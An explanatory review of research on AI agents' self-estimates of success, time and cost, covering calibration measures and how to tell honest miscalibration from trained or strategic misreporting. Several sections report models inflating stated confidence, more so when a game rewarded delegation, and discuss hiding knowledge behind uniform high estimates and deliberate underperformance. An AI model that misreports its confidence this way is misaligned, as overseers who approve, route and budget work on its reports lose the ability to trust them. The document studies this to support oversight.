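# Telling honest miscalibration from strategic misreporting in AI agents' self-estimates

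## What a self-estimate is and the ways it can be wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, running commands, reading the results and choosing the next step. A self-estimate is the agent's stated forecast of its own success probability, running time or cost. For example, an engineer might ask a coding agent about a bug in a login service before it starts work, and the agent might answer that it has a 90% chance of fixing the bug, in about 20 minutes, for $2. The engineer, who must decide whether to approve the run, is the overseer, a role that software can also fill.

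Self-estimates are often wrong, and mostly too optimistic. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that agents which succeeded on 22% of a set of coding tasks estimated their success rate at 77% when they reviewed the finished work. Such an error can arise because the agent misjudged itself or because it reported something other than what it believed. The two causes need different remedies, but an overseer who has only the estimate and the outcome cannot tell which remedy is needed.

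Self-estimates matter because overseers act on them. The simplest use is deciding when an agent needs approval. Cognition's release note *Devin 2.1* (2025) describes a coding agent that rates its confidence green, yellow or red and waits for the user's approval when it is unsure of its plan. Users can also have it rate a whole backlog of issues and give it only the ones it rates highest. Cognition reported that green ratings were twice as likely as red ones to lead to a merged code change, which is encouraging but doesn't show how often either colour succeeded. Kaddour and colleagues envisaged using estimates made partway through a run to stop it early, and low estimates on finished work to send it to a human reviewer. For budgets, *BAGEN* (2026) tests whether an agent can tell if a task will succeed on the money left, recognise failure early enough to save some of it, and give a sound cost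 range when success is possible.

Routing, the choice of which agent gets the job, shows most plainly what a wrong number costs. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold for handing a task from a weaker agent to a stronger one. The weaker agent should hand over when its chance of success falls below

$$q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{C}{L}$$

where *q* is the stronger agent's chance of success, *γ* the price of handing over, *L* the loss from a failed task and *C* what the weaker agent would still spend to finish. Say the stronger agent succeeds 90% of the time and costs $5, a failure costs $50, and the weaker agent has its $2 still to spend. The threshold is then 0.84. A stated 0.90 keeps the login bug with the weaker agent. If its true chance is 0.60, the expected cost of keeping it there is $22, against $10 for handing it over.

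### Scoring a batch of estimates

A single failure is weak evidence that an estimate was wrong, since a task with a 90% chance of success still fails one time in ten. The standard measures therefore need a batch of tasks. In the invented example below, two agents complete the same six of ten tasks but state different estimates beforehand.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
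| Completed | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Agent A states | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Agent B states | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

An agent is calibrated if it completes 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 0.70 chance of success, and likewise for every other probability it states. Agent A estimates 0.60 for every task and completes 60% of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. Agent B completes five of the six tasks it rates at 0.90 (83%) and only one of the four it rates at 0.70 (25%). Overconfidence is the mean estimate minus the success rate, which is zero for A and 0.82 − 0.60 = 0.22 for B.

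Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses calibration into one number. It sorts the estimates into bins, takes the distance between the mean estimate and the success rate in each bin, and averages those distances, weighting each bin by its number of tasks:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}_k - \text{mean estimate}_k\bigr|$$

With one bin for each stated value, B's ECE is 0.6 × |0.83 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.25 − 0.70|, or 0.04 + 0.18 = 0.22. This equals B's overconfidence only because B's estimates are too high in both bins. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the overconfidence figure but should not cancel in ECE. Whether they cancel in ECE depends on the choice of bins, which *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out was left open in the original formulation. Suppose a third agent states 0.50 on five tasks and completes them all, then states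 0.70 on five more and completes one. With separate bins, its ECE is 0.50. With both values in one bin, the mean estimate and the success rate are both 0.60, so the ECE is zero. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, notes that ECE is still widely used despite several works arguing against it, and suspects this may be because it is easy and good enough for most purposes.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between the estimate *r* and the outcome *y*, coded 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better:

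$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(r_i - y_i)^2$$

Agent A scores (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.240. Agent B is overconfident but scores almost the same, 0.242.

Unlike A, B shows discrimination, the ability to separate tasks it will complete from tasks it will fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen completed task received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Six completed and four failed tasks make 24 pairs of one completed and one failed task. All of A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. B orders 15 pairs correctly, ties eight and gets one wrong, so its AUROC is (15 + 4)/24, or 0.79.

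A is calibrated, but its constant 0.60 does not help the overseer decide which tasks to hold back. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same case, a constant 0.6, to show that calibration does not guarantee discrimination. B is overconfident, but its estimates help separate likely successes from likely failures. An overseer who approved only B's 0.90 tasks would have got five successes and one failure. Once she had a record of how B's estimates compared with its results, she could read 0.90 as 0.83 and 0.70 as 0.25, which cuts the Brier score on this batch to 0.158. Relabelling cannot improve A's score, because A gives every task the same estimate and that estimate already matches the batch's success rate.

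Real models often resemble B. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling tasks they could do from tasks they could not. Such overconfidence is easy to correct. When Kaddour and colleagues told a reviewing agent built on GPT-5.2-Codex to hunt for bugs, its estimates fell by an average of 0.11 for work that passed and 0.12 for work that failed, a shift that added no new information. Rescaling the ordinary estimates afterwards improved calibration far more, with an ECE of 0.01 against 0.30. Poor discrimination is much harder to correct. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that answers 25% of factual questions wrongly and has an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its errors down to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would have to withhold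 52% of its correct ones.

### Belief error and reporting gap

None of these measures mentions what the agent believed. To bring that in, let *p* be the true chance of success, *b* the agent's best internal estimate and *r* the figure it reports. Then

$$r - p = (b - p) + (r - b)$$

The first bracket is the belief error and the second is the reporting gap. Suppose the agent facing the login bug reports a 0.90 chance of success, but its own best estimate is 0.75 and its true chance is 0.60. It overstates its chances by 0.30, of which 0.15 is belief error and 0.15 is reporting gap. The same arithmetic works for minutes and dollars. If the agent states 20 minutes, expects 30, and takes 45 on average for jobs of this sort, its stated time is 25 minutes too low. Of those, 15 come from misjudgment and 10 from low-balling, which means stating less time or money than it expects to need.

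The identity holds for any value of *b*, so the overseer can't use it to work out what the agent believed. Suppose the agent states 0.90 on each of a hundred such tasks and succeeds on about 60. An agent that believed 0.90 and reported it faithfully would produce this record, and so would one that believed 0.60 and added 0.30. With a thousand more tasks, the overseer could measure the 0.30 gap more precisely, but she still couldn't determine how much of it came from the agent's belief and how much from its reporting.

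*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) makes the same point a formal condition of its impossibility result for truthful reporting. The condition is that the estimate that most benefits a distorting agent is also one that some more capable agent would give honestly, and that the overseer receives no other signal that separates the two. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) shows how trust makes the problem worse. If an overseer assumes that high reports are honest, she attributes a failure after a high report to bad luck, so bluffing doesn't harm the agent's reputation.

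The two parts can also cancel. An agent that believes 0.75, states 0.60 and succeeds 60% of the time states its success rate accurately but does not report what it believes. Lovén and Tarkoma distinguish two senses of "calibrated", and this agent meets only the first. In the forecasting sense, the stated probabilities match long-run frequencies, so the sum in the identity averages zero at each stated level. In the sense common in work on eliciting beliefs, the report matches the reporter's own probability, so the reporting gap is zero. A sincere but overconfident agent that believes and states 0.90, when its true probability of success is 0.60, is calibrated in the second sense but badly miscalibrated in the first.

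Calibration in the first sense therefore cannot establish that a model is honest. Stephanie Lin and colleagues remarked that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person, which they called compatible with "a certain kind of dishonesty" (cited in Keeling and Street, 2024, *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*). Yona and colleagues use the second sense to define a target, "faithful uncertainty", which requires the wording of each answer to match the model's internal uncertainty, whereas frequencies can only be checked across a batch of answers. Most work on language models uses "miscalibration" in the frequency sense, for any mismatch between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, whatever the cause.

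Arghal and colleagues separated errors in reporting from errors in judgment by giving a language model its true chance of success on each task in a simulated game. Any distortion therefore had to arise when the model reported its confidence. The model still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks where its prompt had given it poor odds. On real work, nobody can tell an agent its true chance of success, so the cause of an inflated estimate remains uncertain.

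### Three explanations of an inflated estimate

The most innocent explanation for an overconfident self-estimate is honest error, where the agent reports what it believes but its belief is too optimistic. One case in Kaddour and colleagues appears to be an example. An agent reviewed a one-line patch to OpenLibrary, a book catalogue, found that it followed the pattern of the surrounding code, and estimated an 85% chance of success. A second agent, told to look for faults, noticed that a later function would drop the new field, and estimated 25%. The patch failed, and the first agent had probably missed the flaw. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes such beliefs as miscalibrated but held in good faith, and distinguishes them from stated probabilities that training has distorted.

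Such distortion is the second explanation, a trained reporting habit, which is a reporting gap that comes from training and does not change with what the current report earns. Its most likely source is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to imitate people's ratings of answers and the language model then learns to score well with it. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached high and low confidence scores to identical answers. The reward models consistently gave higher ratings to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad. Language models trained this way also mostly stated confidence near the top of a 0-to-10 scale, while the versions from before this training had used more of the scale. A later literature review in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*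 (2026) likewise reports that a pre-trained model's raw word probabilities are generally well calibrated and that subsequent training makes them less so.

If a habit of this sort exists, it should appear in the same form on unrelated questions. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for it inside two small models and found a compact set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that raises stated confidence. Within each model, most of the ten most influential components were the same across three sets of factual questions. This overlap fits a general habit better than separate misjudgments, but doesn't prove one, because the method measures the confidence a model expresses, not its underlying uncertainty.

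Self-estimates also depend on the form of the question. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that in uncertain cases a model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number. A model's belief seems unlikely to change that much with the answer format, so much of the difference presumably comes from how the model reports that belief.

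Strategic misreporting, the third explanation, is a reporting gap caused by what the agent gains from the report, so it changes when the gain changes. The test is whether the agent would still have said 0.90 if approval had not depended on it. In another experiment, Arghal and colleagues asked a model for its confidence on multiple-choice mathematics questions, first plainly and then inside a game that rewarded it whenever the user delegated the question to it. When asked plainly, the model reported an average confidence of 0.822, which exceeded its accuracy of 0.726 by 0.096. Inside the game, the excess doubled to 0.192. The increase came with the change in rewards, or at least with a prompt describing them, which indicates strategy. The original 0.096 could be honest error, habit or both, and the comparison cannot separate them.

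Habit and strategy are harder to separate than the definitions suggest, because a habit of inflating estimates comes from training that rewarded inflation. Misreporting counts as strategic if the gap changes with the agent's current incentives. An agent trained to raise its estimates whenever a prompt mentions approval would therefore count as strategic, even if it did nothing resembling calculation and had no plan to deceive.

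### What "belief" can mean for a language model

All of this depends on *b*, but it is disputed whether a language model has anything that should be called a belief. Researchers use the word "belief" in two senses.

On one view, belief is an internal signal that predicts outcomes. A researcher trains a small separate model, called a probe, to read a forecast from the language model's internal activations. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a probe whose forecasts were better calibrated than the model's stated ones. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model encoded its accuracy and its stated confidence in nearly orthogonal directions, suggesting that the two had little to do with each other. But a network can hold information without believing it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that belief requires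 a particular kind of internal state, one that aims at truth. Yamin and colleagues have the more practical worry that, because probes usually learn from labelled examples, part of what a probe appears to find in the model may have come from the researcher.

In the other sense, a belief is whatever estimate guides the agent's choices. Yamin and colleagues set two conditions for a stated probability to count as a belief in this sense. First, it must be a sufficient statistic: once an observer knows the stated figure, the agent's choices carry no further information about the outcome. If they do, the agent has information that the figure leaves out. Second, it must guide action, so that choices shift systematically as the figure rises. Smolin and Wilder (2026) built a test from this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked each model 16 differently worded questions about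 each of 500 cases in three fields, including kidney-disease screening and the hidden-role game Werewolf, and fitted a single hidden number per case. For the most capable models, the number inferred from one group of answers predicted the rest well, typically ranking 80 to 95% of pairs correctly, where chance would give 50%. It predicted the answers of weak models much less well.

A model's internal confidence signal can affect its behavior. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B abstained from answering less often when they strengthened such a signal and more often when they weakened it. They also found that stated confidence and output probabilities each reflected only part of a richer internal state.

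The two meanings can give different verdicts on the same agent. Barkan and colleagues offered models paid coding contracts with a penalty for failure, and the models accepted and declined them roughly as a rational agent would if it trusted its own inflated estimates. Judged by their choices, the models believed their estimates, so the inflation was belief error. If a probe on the same models had given 0.60 where they stated 0.90, the same reports would show a reporting gap under the first meaning.

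Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, require much more than either meaning alone. They count an internal representation as belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used in producing the output. They also reject the argument that a language model believes nothing because it only predicts the next word. They reply that this confuses the goal of training with how the trained system achieves it, since keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have degrees of belief, but call the evidence inconclusive. They warn that the usual ways of measuring degrees of belief (asking the model, sampling repeated answers, reading its output probabilities) may fail to track them even if they exist. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept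 all of their results and still decline to use the word "belief".

However that argument is settled, telling honest error from misreporting requires a quantity that an observer can measure separately from the report and that predicts what the agent does. If no such quantity exists, as may be the case for weaker models, there is no fact about whether an estimate was honest.

Even in capable models, *b* can change from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and about half the variation in the resulting probabilities came from which line of reasoning each copy had followed. An agent's belief, in the useful sense, therefore belongs to one run at one moment. If an overseer compares an estimate from one run with a choice from another, the two may not match even when neither run misreported anything.

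## How well agents forecast their own success

The direct way to measure a model's self-knowledge is to ask for its chance of success on many tasks, have it attempt them, and compare its estimates with the results. Barkan and colleagues did this with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python programming problems. They showed each model a problem, told it not to solve it, and asked how likely it was to get the problem right in a single attempt. Separately, they had the model write the code. They tested Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They turned off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could have solved the problem before giving its estimate, which would then no longer have been a forecast.

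Every model was overconfident, and more capable models weren't reliably less overconfident or better at ranking problems by how likely they were to solve them. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell and AUROC seemed to rise with capability, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. The Claude models also had more room to improve, since most of them ranked the problems less accurately than several of the Llama and GPT models.

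Barkan and colleagues told each model that predicting success and then failing would "lead to a very costly mistake". If anything, this warning gave the models a reason to state low estimates, but every model still overestimated its chance of success.

### Harder tasks and newer models

A single attempt at a task is a noisy measure of an agent's ability. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) ran each task 32 times so they could compare an agent's forecast with its success rate on that task. The agents worked at a computer's command line, for instance to configure a server. GLM-5.2, a large open model, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points on the easier of two task sets and by 15 on the harder. Of two small models, Tmax-9B overestimated by 22 points on the easier set and 24 on the harder, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41.

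On a task involving token authentication over a web connection, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Qwen3.5-9B may have based its forecast on how routine the task looked, which is much the same for every model, rather than on its own ability. Its forecasts did reflect difficulty to some extent, since on another task it forecast 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts.

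All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell, so the size of their overconfidence depended on the tasks as well as the model. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a literature survey, describes small models as overconfident on all kinds of tasks and larger ones as overconfident mainly on difficult tasks. Some models in the MarketBench study were underconfident instead. An overseer therefore can't use a 40-point gap on one benchmark to correct forecasts for her own backlog.

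Models from the second half of 2026 still overestimate themselves. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 100 simulated household tasks. Before each task, the model forecast which requirements it would meet and gave a probability that this forecast was exactly right. AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.87, which is high for estimates made before attempting a task, but ECE ranged from 0.14 to 0.55.

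Two features of the design affect how to read those figures. The tasks ranged from a simple bodily action to jobs with several goals in a fixed order, and tasks that differ this much are easier to rank than uniformly hard ones. The researchers also disrupted about half of the runs, for example by making the simulated body drop an object, so some of the early optimism may reflect problems that no forecaster could have foreseen.

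Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) set a much harder test in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* In August 2026 they asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed those that were badly stated or already settled, 87 remained. The model gave itself a 62% chance on average and settled nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 0.50 every time. Its estimates were still useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled three of the eight conjectures it rated in the 0.80s and two of the 42 it rated in the 0.50s.

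Part of this gap comes from the way the list was made. A forecaster whose errors are as often too low as too high will still look overconfident on a list of only the problems it rates above 50%, because the list keeps more of the problems it overrated. An engineer who gives an agent only the issues it rates highest will see the same effect. The request also ruled out figures below 0.50, so a model short of good candidates had to rate weaker ones at 0.50 or more to reach a hundred. Almost half of the 87 were in the lowest band. Khaitan and colleagues also didn't hold effort constant across problems, so the ranking may have held up partly because the model worked harder on the problems it rated highest.

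None of these studies includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The experiments that give the most evidence about what causes overconfidence used models from around the end of 2025.

### Learning from failure

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave the models a reason to forecast well. They offered each model nine simulated work contracts in a row, each to solve one BigCodeBench problem. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded, and it could see the full history at each new offer.

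The researchers drew the contracts from 271 problems that all of the original models could solve and 193 that none of them could. They used all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable problems across nine contracts, so half of all contracts were solvable. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, as would one that declined every contract. A perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract.

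Only some of the models learned from their earlier contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted too many at first, but by the fifth it was accepting about half. Its profits rose because it took fewer risks, not because it got better at telling solvable from unsolvable problems, and its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero, even though its prompt described failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet. Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, the share of problems that were solvable.

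### Whether the choices show sincere forecasts

Barkan and colleagues tested how closely the models' choices followed their stated odds. They grouped the contracts by how much the model had earned so far, and looked in each group for a cut-off probability above which the model accepted and below which it declined. One cut-off per group correctly predicted nearly all of each model's decisions.

The cut-offs also reveal each model's attitude to risk. At the cut-off, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining. If $w$ is its profit so far, $u(w)$ the value that it places on that profit, and $p_T$ the cut-off, then

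$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

Barkan and colleagues fixed $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$ and solved for the remaining values one at a time. For example, a hypothetical cut-off of 0.70 at zero profit gives $u(-1) = -0.7/0.3 \approx -2.3$, so losing a dollar counts about 2.3 times as much as gaining one. A risk-neutral agent would have a cut-off of 0.50. For every model, utility increased with the amount of money, as it should for a rational agent, and every model was risk-averse.

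Barkan and colleagues take this as support for the view that models report their confidence reliably, but an agent that consistently inflated its estimates would pass the same test. Suppose an agent is indifferent to risk and adds 0.20 to every belief before reporting it. It would accept whenever it believed its chance was above 0.50, which means whenever it stated more than 0.70. Its choices would fit a cut-off perfectly, and its inflation would appear in the equation as risk aversion. The test shows that the choices follow the order of the stated probabilities, but it can't show that those probabilities are at the right level. The format also made agreement between the probabilities and the choices likely, since the model wrote both on one line, with the probability first.

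The profits are better evidence of honest error. The prompt told the models to maximise profit, and an inflated forecast earned nothing in itself. A model that knew its real chances should therefore have declined the bad contracts, whatever forecast it stated. GPT-4.1 kept earning about nothing, and its poor choices were those it would have made if it sincerely believed its forecasts. The case is less clear for Sonnet 3.5, because its acceptances fell much further than its forecasts did. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, which makes a small loss of confidence change many decisions. Alternatively, failure may have changed what guided the model's choices more than it changed the forecasts it reported.

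### Forecasts during the work

An agent halfway through a task has seen the code, tried something and read the error messages, so its forecasts ought to improve. Barkan and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in open-source software. They allowed each agent 70 tool calls per task and asked it to estimate its chance of success after every call and again after it submitted its work. The agents ran on five OpenAI and five Claude models. The prompt told them that what mattered was the accuracy of their estimates, not whether they fixed the fault.

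For most models the extra information didn't help. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better after submitting than at the first step at telling which tasks they would complete and which they would fail. The Sonnet models improved at this early on, then ended up worse than they started, because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would complete but then slowly gained it on tasks they would fail. Models with reasoning turned on did no better than the others, which surprised the researchers.

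By contrast, Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell as the work progressed. They randomly selected 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set on which a typical fix changes 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 35%, 22% and 27% of the tasks, respectively. A second agent built on the same model read the first agent's work so far and estimated its chance of success when a quarter, a half and three quarters of the steps were done. From the first estimate to the last, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.47 for GPT, from 0.87 to 0.67 for Gemini and from 0.58 to 0.17 for Claude, which left Claude underconfident.

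The researchers call this drop in confidence "cold feet", and it revealed almost nothing about whether a run would succeed. Average confidence on tasks that would succeed stayed within 0.05 of the average on tasks that would fail. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on successful runs (0.46) than on failed ones (0.38). Gemini may be an exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point, although that figure is imprecise because Gemini had only 22 successes.

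Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer and told it to look for signs of confusion. That instruction may explain some of the falling confidence. If so, an overseer who watches an agent's confidence change during a run learns little about the run, because the change partly reflects how the question was asked.

How well an agent's stated confidence predicts success also depends on the kind of task. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open models report their confidence at every step of research questions that required many web searches. Halfway through, stated confidence averaged 77%, while the success rate was 31%. The AUROC of that confidence was at most about 0.60 halfway through and reached 0.85 at the last step. On command-line tasks, three models already had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through.

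Li and colleagues explain the difference by how often agents change course. On BrowseComp, one of their sets of research questions, 87% of runs contained at least one change of direction, and the average run had more than eight. An agent's confidence in a line of search is a poor predictor of the outcome if the agent is about to abandon it. In command-line tasks, earlier actions leave files and settings behind, so agents switch less and early confidence stays relevant. An agent that changes course often could report its confidence in its current approach honestly and still give the overseer a useless forecast.

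### Reviewing finished work

Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates before and after the work. Beforehand, the estimating agent could read the task and the code but couldn't run or change anything. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch in place. A third version of the prompt, which the researchers call adversarial, told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
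|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Overconfidence, before the work | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Overconfidence, ordinary review | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Overconfidence, bug-hunting review | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| AUROC, before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, bug-hunting review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

After an ordinary review, GPT put its chance of success at 73%, Gemini at 77% and Claude at 61%. Gemini's estimates before it started work averaged 99%, so they could barely distinguish one task from another.

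Seeing the patch didn't help the agents rank the tasks, and may have hurt. All three models had a slightly lower AUROC after an ordinary review than before the work, but with 100 tasks the differences are well within chance. For GPT, the 95% intervals run from 0.50 to 0.75 before and from 0.46 to 0.70 after. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer and draws attention away from the task's difficulty. On a request to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the first agent gave a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on the exact name of an outside setting that it couldn't look up. The reviewer saw tidy code and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

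This contrasts with the strong final-step figures from the research questions. An agent answering one of those questions can check whether the person it found meets every condition. A software patch has to pass tests that the reviewer can't see or run, so a well-written but incorrect patch looks much like a correct one.

Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable either. If an estimate above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the three models' predictions before starting work matched on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. The bug-hunting prompt reduced agreement to 44% of tasks and raised the share of shared predictions that were correct to 38%. Much of the original agreement must have arisen because all three models nearly always gave estimates above 50%.

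### A shift or a signal

The bug-hunting prompt reduced overconfidence for all three models and raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. The reviewer might have either lowered its estimates for all patches by about the same amount, or found real faults and lowered its estimates more for the bad patches. A uniform reduction improves calibration when estimates are too high, but it doesn't help distinguish good patches from bad ones.

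Kaddour and colleagues separated these by measuring how far each estimate fell between the ordinary review and the bug-hunting one. Let $D_{\text{pass}}$ be the average fall for patches that worked and $D_{\text{fail}}$ the average fall for patches that didn't. Then

$$\text{new gap} = \text{old gap} + (D_{\text{fail}} - D_{\text{pass}})$$

where the gap is the average estimate for working patches minus the average for failed ones. A uniform shift makes the two falls equal, so the gap stays where it was. New information makes $D_{\text{fail}}$ larger, and the gap widens.

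GPT showed the uniform shift described earlier. Gemini's estimates fell by 0.05 for good patches and 0.18 for bad ones (*p* = 0.18), and Claude's fell by 0.08 and 0.16 (*p* = 0.09). Neither difference is statistically significant, though both are in the direction expected if the models could tell good patches from bad.

The gap between estimates for good and bad patches can widen even if the reviewer has learned nothing. Suppose the reviewer squares every estimate. An estimate of 0.90 falls by 0.09 to 0.81, while one of 0.60 falls by 0.24 to 0.36. If the bad patches already had slightly lower estimates, those estimates will fall further on average. Squaring doesn't change AUROC, because it preserves the order of the estimates. AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude, so the case for signal doesn't rest on the unequal falls alone, but a larger sample would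 be needed to settle whether the signal is real.

The same caution applies to the rescaling that brought GPT's ECE down to 0.01. An overseer could get an ECE of zero on those 100 tasks by ignoring the agent and writing 0.35 every time. With an AUROC of 0.58, the rescaled estimates can't have been much more useful than that. Rescaling helps more when the ranking is good. Yang and colleagues fitted a curve that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy. On tasks left out of the fit, it reduced the ECE of pre-task forecasts from 0.14–0.55 to 0.07–0.13.

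### Comparison with people

People are overconfident too. The psychologist Trent Cash and colleagues asked human participants and four chatbots to predict how well they would do at trivia, at forecasting American football games and Academy Awards, and at identifying drawings. Both groups tended to overrate themselves beforehand, and their success rates were fairly similar, according to Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, written for Carnegie Mellon University. When asked afterwards how they had done, people tended to lower their estimates, while the chatbots tended to become more overconfident. Cash gives the example of a person who predicts 18 correct answers, gets 15 and then guesses 16. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 drawings, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified more than 14.

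Later agents do somewhat better at this. In Li and colleagues' study, average confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end, still about twice the success rate. There is no comparable human figure for long programming tasks because, as Barkan and colleagues note, paying people to attempt them would cost far too much. They also cite Xu and colleagues, who found that language models' confidence responds less to difficulty than people's does. That fits the command-line results, where forecasts fell by less than success did. Overconfidence is too common among people to count as evidence that a model is hiding something, but the weak response to difficulty and to results needs an explanation.

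### What the results say about cause

Weak discrimination is the main evidence for honest error. An agent that knew which tasks it would fail, and added 0.30 to every estimate to win approval, would still rank the tasks well, so its AUROC would be high and only its calibration would suffer. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied ranked their tasks badly, which suggests that they had little private knowledge to distort. Poor self-knowledge also limits some kinds of deliberate deception. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent has to know which questions it can answer if it wants to score a set amount below its real ability, and that an overconfident agent would score lower than it intended.

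One gap in this argument is that an agent can also hide what it knows by giving every task the same high estimate, which removes any ranking between tasks. Gemini's average estimate of 99% before the work could mean that it had no idea which tasks were hard, or that it had some idea and didn't report it. We can't tell which from the estimates.

A low AUROC also doesn't always mean poor self-knowledge. Suppose an agent's true chance of success is 0.50 on half of its tasks and 0.20 on the rest, for an overall success rate of 35%, and it knows and reports both figures exactly. Its AUROC is only 0.66, because luck decides so many of the outcomes. Luck affects real agents too. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on scientific tasks five times in each set-up, and in 42% of set-ups some runs finished and others didn't. GPT's AUROC of 0.62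 before the work may therefore be closer to the best possible score than it seems. Poor ranking still can't explain the overconfidence, since the hypothetical agent has a low AUROC but is perfectly calibrated.

The models' estimates were too high even though no model stood to gain approval, money or work from a high one. This is evidence against the models strategically inflating their estimates in response to explicit rewards. Barkan and colleagues warned of costly mistakes in one experiment, rewarded good choices in another and asked for accurate estimates in the third. Suvarna and colleagues asked for a number and mentioned no reward.

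If training has favoured confident answers, as the reward models studied by Leng and colleagues did, a model may inflate its estimates even when the prompt offers no reward for doing so. Either this trained habit or honest error could produce much of what these studies found: nearly every model gave high estimates, estimates were high even before work began, and they fell only slightly after failure. Wiedmann and colleagues report that agents are better calibrated when they know more about the task, but this doesn't show which explanation is right. The extra information also improved the agents' results, which would narrow the gap between forecasts and results even if the forecasts stayed the same.

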